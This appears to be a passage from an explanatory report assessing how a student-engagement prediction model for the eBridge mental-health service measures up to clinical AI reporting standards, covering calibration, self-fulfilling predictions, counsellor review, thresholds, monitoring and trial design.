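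DECIDE-AI is the oldest of the three. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) lists 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI, agreed on in consultation with 151 experts in 18 countries. Staff who use the tool count as participants in the study, because an experienced counsellor and a new one may respond differently to the same flag. A comparison group is optional, since these early studies are usually too small to show whether patients do better. The checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, also requires researchers to state who will use the tool and where it fits into care.

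### How the eBridge model measures up

Cho and colleagues do much of what the standards require. They tested EngageTriBoost on students it had not learned from, gave margins of error, explained how they filled in missing answers, and kept the artificial students out of the test group. The table shows the main gaps.

| Item | What Cho and colleagues report | Why the gap matters to a student |
|---|---|---|
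| Calibration | That the model is better calibrated, but no figures | A counsellor cannot tell whether a score of 30% means that 30 in 100 such students log in |
| Confusion matrix | Precision and recall, but not how many test students logged in | Nobody can check exactly how many students the model misses |
| Results by group | None | The model could miss Black students more often without anyone noticing |
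| Outside validation | None, though they say it is needed | A student elsewhere may get a score that is wrong for her university |
| Time limit | Whether a student ever logged in, with no deadline | The service may give up on a student who would have logged in a month later |
| Threshold and action | No threshold; reminders or a counsellor's call as suggestions | She cannot know whether a flag will bring her a message or cost her a place |

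The missing calibration figures matter more than usual because the researchers added artificial students to the training data. If they added enough to make the two groups equal in size, the training data would contain one student who logged in for every student who did not, compared with 0.6 among real students. The model would then tend to overstate each student's odds of logging in by about two-thirds, so a student with a real chance of 30% would get a score of about 42%. If the university phoned everyone with a score below 40%, she would not get a call, although her real chance is below the cutoff. TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI both cover whether researchers corrected the probabilities after this kind of balancing, and Cho and colleagues mention no correction.

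Neither checklist mentions a confusion matrix, but TRIPOD+AI requires the number of people with the outcome in each analysis. With that number, a reader could rebuild the matrix for log-ins from the precision and recall. A matrix would also help readers find mistakes. For message posting, Cho and colleagues report that LightGBM had a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.93 and an F1 score of 0.93. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because F1 cannot exceed the average of precision and recall, which here is 0.84.

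Reporting results by group would be harder, although Cho and colleagues say researchers should do it. About 7% of the students were Black, so the test group of 335 probably included about 25 Black students, of whom perhaps nine logged in. If the model identified four of those nine, that would not show whether it works worse for Black students. If the researchers rotated the test group until every student had been in it once, they could use results for all 124 or so Black students in the sample. That is still a small number, but it could reveal a large difference.

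PROBAST+AI also has a question on data leakage, where information about the test group gets into the training. Cho and colleagues describe filling in missing answers from the five most similar students before they describe setting aside the test group. If they worked in that order, some missing answers in the training data were filled in partly from test students' answers. The effect on the results is probably small. Cho and colleagues also do not justify their sample size. About 500 of the training students logged in, which is fewer than five for each of the model's 108 inputs.

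On PROBAST, a tool for assessing risk of bias in prediction studies, the predictors and the outcome would probably rate well, since the intake answers were available before anyone logged in and a log-in is easy to define. The analysis would probably rate as high risk, because PROBAST also covers performance measures such as calibration and net benefit, which the evaluation does not appear to report. That would put the whole evaluation at high risk of bias. The AUC of 0.67 could still be about right, since it does not depend on calibration.

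### Why an explanation does not make a flag right

Cho and colleagues produced SHAP explanations for individual students as well as for the whole group. In a live service, a counsellor might see a student's explanation beside their flag. Suppose the model gives the average student a 40% chance of logging in. For a student called Maya, it adds 10 points for chronic pain and 8 for suicidal thoughts, and subtracts 4 for stigma. Her score is 54%, so the service flags her as likely to log in.

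SHAP figures always add up to the score in this way, but the calculation doesn't take into account whether Maya will log in. Another student with the same answers would get the same score and the same explanation, even if only one of them logged in. In the test, half of EngageTriBoost's log-in flags were wrong, and SHAP could have produced a neat explanation for each wrong flag.

An explanation can even refer to an answer the student never gave. If Maya skipped the question about stigma, the model would use a value estimated from similar students, and the counsellor would read that stigma had lowered her score. Explanations can still help staff find such errors if the screen shows which answers are estimates.

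Vasey and colleagues considered including interpretability, meaning how well people can understand a tool's results, in DECIDE-AI. They left it out because there is no accepted way to measure it, and some of their experts argued that a result can be clinically valuable even if no one can interpret it. A counsellor deciding whether to rely on Maya's flag would learn more from how often such flags have been right than from an explanation of it.

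### Predictions that bring about what they predict

A flag can also come true because of how the service acted on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of the side effects. It builds a survival model and treats only the patients predicted to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients now die even sooner. The difference in survival between patients with fast-growing and slow-growing tumours grows, and the model's AUC rises.

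The same could happen with eBridge. Among 1,000 students, the model would expect 700 not to log in, but 225 of those would log in anyway. The table compares two hypothetical scenarios. In the first, the counsellors stop writing to all 700 to save time, and only 75 of them log in. In the second, the counsellors keep writing and also phone the 700, and 325 log in.

| | Counsellors write to everyone | They stop writing to the 700 | They also phone the 700 |
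|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged students who log in | 225 | 75 | 325 |
| Flags that come true | 68% | 89% | 54% |
| AUC of the flag | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| All students who log in | 375 | 225 | 475 |

(The AUC here is for the yes-or-no flag, so in the first column it is lower than the 0.67 for the full score.)

The model scores best on both accuracy measures when the service helps the fewest students, and worst when it helps the most. A university that judged the tool by accuracy would keep the version that lost 150 students and might switch off the one that gained 100.

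Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that in simple cases three facts can distinguish harm from benefit: whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, whether everyone or nobody got the help before, and whether the AUC rose or fell. If everyone used to get the help and now only people with good prospects do, a rising AUC is a sign of harm. A falling AUC is a sign of benefit if nobody used to get the help and people with poor prospects now do. The proofs cover only models with a single yes-or-no characteristic, so a university could not simply apply the rule to a model with 108 inputs. But the simulations suggest that harmful self-fulfilling predictions do not require extreme conditions.

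A calibration check would at least show that something had changed. When the counsellors stop writing, the share of flagged students who log in falls from 32% to 11%, so the old probabilities are much too high. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for the same simple cases, that a model can stay well calibrated after launch only if the service treats people as before or the changed treatment makes no difference to them. A tool that has any effect should therefore be expected to lose some calibration.

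If the university treats the change as ordinary drift and resets the probabilities, as is usual, the model will estimate these students' chance of logging in at 11%. The counsellors will then have even less reason to write to them, and the records will no longer show that a third of them used to log in.

The eBridge trial cannot show how large this effect would be. Its counsellors wrote to every student who had not written to them, so nobody knows how many would have logged in without the messages. EngageTriBoost's predictions therefore apply to a service that messages all such students, and may be wrong for one that does not.

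### Having a counsellor check the flags

The most obvious safeguard is to let a counsellor overrule the score, but people may defer to a computer even when they are free to disagree. Vasey and colleagues note that staff adjust their trust in a tool as they see its results, and that this trust affects their decisions whether or not the tool deserves it. They left trust out of DECIDE-AI for the same reason they left out interpretability, so a study can follow the whole checklist without reporting how much staff defer to the tool.

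Self-fulfilling predictions would make the problem worse. Counsellors who stopped writing to the flagged students would see 89% of the flags prove correct and could reasonably conclude that the model was very good.

Counsellors who rely on their own judgement instead of the model may not do better either. At the Stockholm clinic, therapists predicted outcomes less accurately than simple statistical models. Review is most useful when the counsellor has information that the model lacks, such as what a student has said in a message. Before a student writes, an eBridge counsellor has only the same intake answers as the model, so checking the flag at that point would probably add little.

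A service can test whether its review works by having counsellors record their own predictions before they see the scores, then comparing the predictions and the scores with what happened. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* recommends recording from an early stage how clinicians review, override or act on a model's recommendations. If the students whose flags counsellors overrule do what the counsellors predicted, the review is worth the time.

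### Thresholds and the right to refuse

The students affected by a tool's errors may weigh those errors differently from the staff who choose its threshold. De Choudhury (2025), in *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes*, writes that most algorithms for detecting mental illness from social media were developed without the people they affect most, and warns that this can lead to mistrust and violated expectations. There is much less evidence that involving students would produce better thresholds, so the case for involving them rests mainly on fairness.

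Suppose the university plans to phone students who seem unlikely to log in, and asks a group of students how bad an unwanted call would be compared with losing a student unnoticed. If they think losing a student is four times as bad, the university should call anyone with more than a 20% chance of never logging in. If they think a stranger's call about their answers is just as bad, the threshold rises to 50%. In the eBridge trial, 62.5% of students never logged in, so a 20% threshold would probably mean calling nearly everyone, and the service might not need a model.

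In Northumbria's 2024 enrolment, 39% of students did not agree to the use of their data for mental health, so a university that offers a real choice about being scored should expect many refusals. A student who refuses should still get everything the service sends to unflagged students and be able to ask for the extra call, so that she does not have to give up her privacy to get help. The university must also not treat her refusal as a sign that she will not engage.

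Students also need a way to challenge a flag that has already affected them. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that the Netherlands introduced in 2013 to detect welfare fraud. Because of it, 30,000 parents were wrongly accused, and some ended up with debts of hundreds of thousands of euros. They had no effective way to contest the decisions, which were often based on incorrect data. The scandal led the prime minister and his cabinet to resign. A student who loses her place in a queue because of a flag needs an appeals process, though one who only receives a reminder email does not. Wang and colleagues argue that the staff time needed for proper appeals uses up much of the saving that made the tool attractive.

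### Monitoring the tool after launch

Models are often less accurate outside the setting where they were developed. In 2017 Epic, which also made the no-show model, released a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of American hospitals used it. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found an AUC of only 0.63, after which Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

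The sepsis tool's lower AUC after launch has been presented as evidence that such predictions have limits, but van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that it could also mean the tool is working. If doctors treat flagged patients early and prevent the sepsis, the flags will look like false alarms. The AUC alone cannot show which explanation is right, which is the main difficulty with monitoring a model by its accuracy. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, guidance from the American and European medicines regulators still focuses mostly on predictive performance.

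A university using eBridge should also count how many messages flagged students get, how many log in, and how many start treatment. With those counts, it would have seen within a term that the counsellors had stopped writing and that fewer students were logging in. But year-to-year comparisons can mislead, since a new counselling centre or a pandemic could also change the numbers.

The university could solve much of this problem by treating a random one in ten flagged students exactly as it did before the model. The flags' accuracy in that group would show whether the model had drifted, and comparing the group with the other flagged students would show the effect of acting on the flag. With 700 flagged students a year, the group would include only 70 a year, so detecting anything but a large effect could take several years. Random assignment is also fair only if nobody yet knows whether the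 new treatment is better, as Forsell argued about the Stockholm trial.

### Testing the whole service

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best test. Researchers randomly choose which counsellors get access to the model, then compare the average outcomes of all students in the two groups. The Stockholm trial instead randomised flagged patients, so it measured what extra help did for them. A cluster trial also measures outcomes for unflagged students, who might get less attention because counsellors are busy with the flagged ones.

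A trial's main outcome should be treatment or symptoms, because eBridge got hundreds of students to log in without increasing the share who received treatment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 31% to 36%, a trial would need about 1,400 students in each group, nearly as many as eBridge had. A trial that randomised counsellors instead of students would need more, because students with the same counsellor tend to have similar results. A third group, in which counsellors contact everyone, would show whether the model adds any benefit over this simpler service.

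Before paying for such a trial, a university could run a small live study of the kind DECIDE-AI covers. Vasey and colleagues allow researchers to change the tool at this stage if they do so safely and report the changes. The university could find out whether students understand the messages and whether counsellors have time to act on the flags, then settle the design for the large trial. SPIRIT-AI is a checklist for the trial's plan, and CONSORT-AI is one for its final report.

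### Should a university use such a tool at all?

Wang and colleagues doubt that better testing and design can fix most of these tools. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and examined eight tools in detail, including one that predicts which students will drop out and another that predicts suicide risk among Facebook users. In a draft, they called the whole category "presumptively illegitimate". In the published version (Wang and colleagues, 2024), they argue that it fails on its own terms. In both versions, they say developers should have to show that a tool is not harmful, rather than critics having to prove that it is.

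EngageTriBoost would belong to this category if a service acted on its flags, and most of the seven criticisms would then apply to it. It predicts log-ins, but the university cares whether students get better. Its training data came from students at four universities between 2015 and 2018, and today's students elsewhere may differ. Its predictions are weak, and nobody knows whether they are equally weak for every group. Students who learn about the flags may change their answers. Most importantly, knowing that a student will not log in does not tell a counsellor what would help that student.

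One of the two defences of prediction that Wang and colleagues discuss comes from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who argue that some decisions need only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, and carrying one does not affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy problem like this. Reminders differ from umbrellas because we know that an umbrella keeps off the rain, whereas most of the students who stayed away from eBridge still did not log in after its counsellors wrote to them.

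Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang offer a stronger defence. They point out that governments already use crude rules, such as income cut-offs, whose effects nobody tests and which interest groups can bend in their favour. A prediction might do better. Wang and colleagues answer that people can test rules too, and that a simple formula often predicts about as well as machine learning. The eBridge results give only mixed support to the claim about simple formulas. Logistic regression, a fairly simple formula, had an AUC of 0.60 for log-ins, clearly below EngageTriBoost's 0.67. It did slightly better than EngageTriBoost for message posting (0.56 against 0.52), but both were close to guessing. Zhang and all four critics have since worked together on *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, about connecting predictions to the actions they are meant to guide.

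The trials described earlier are evidence against a complete ban. MetroHealth's model met the definition, and calls to the patients it flagged reduced missed appointments and narrowed a racial gap. The Stockholm insomnia trial had a larger effect, but its algorithm was a spreadsheet with cut-offs that researchers chose partly by clinical judgement, so it probably falls outside the definition.

MetroHealth also did what the critics ask for when it checked its model's calibration by race and then tested the calls in a randomised trial. Not every use needs equally strict proof, and Wang and colleagues themselves say that the need for justification depends on the application. A university could reasonably try a reminder with modest evidence, but it would need far more before using a flag to decide who waits for counselling.

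If 300 students want 200 appointments, the university has to choose among them whether or not it uses a prediction. A counsellor's intuition can also be unfair, and so can a first-come, first-served queue, which favours students who are well enough to ask early. But a student who is 201st in a queue can see why and ask for an exception if she is in danger, while a student ranked by a score based on 108 answers would first have to find out that the score exists.
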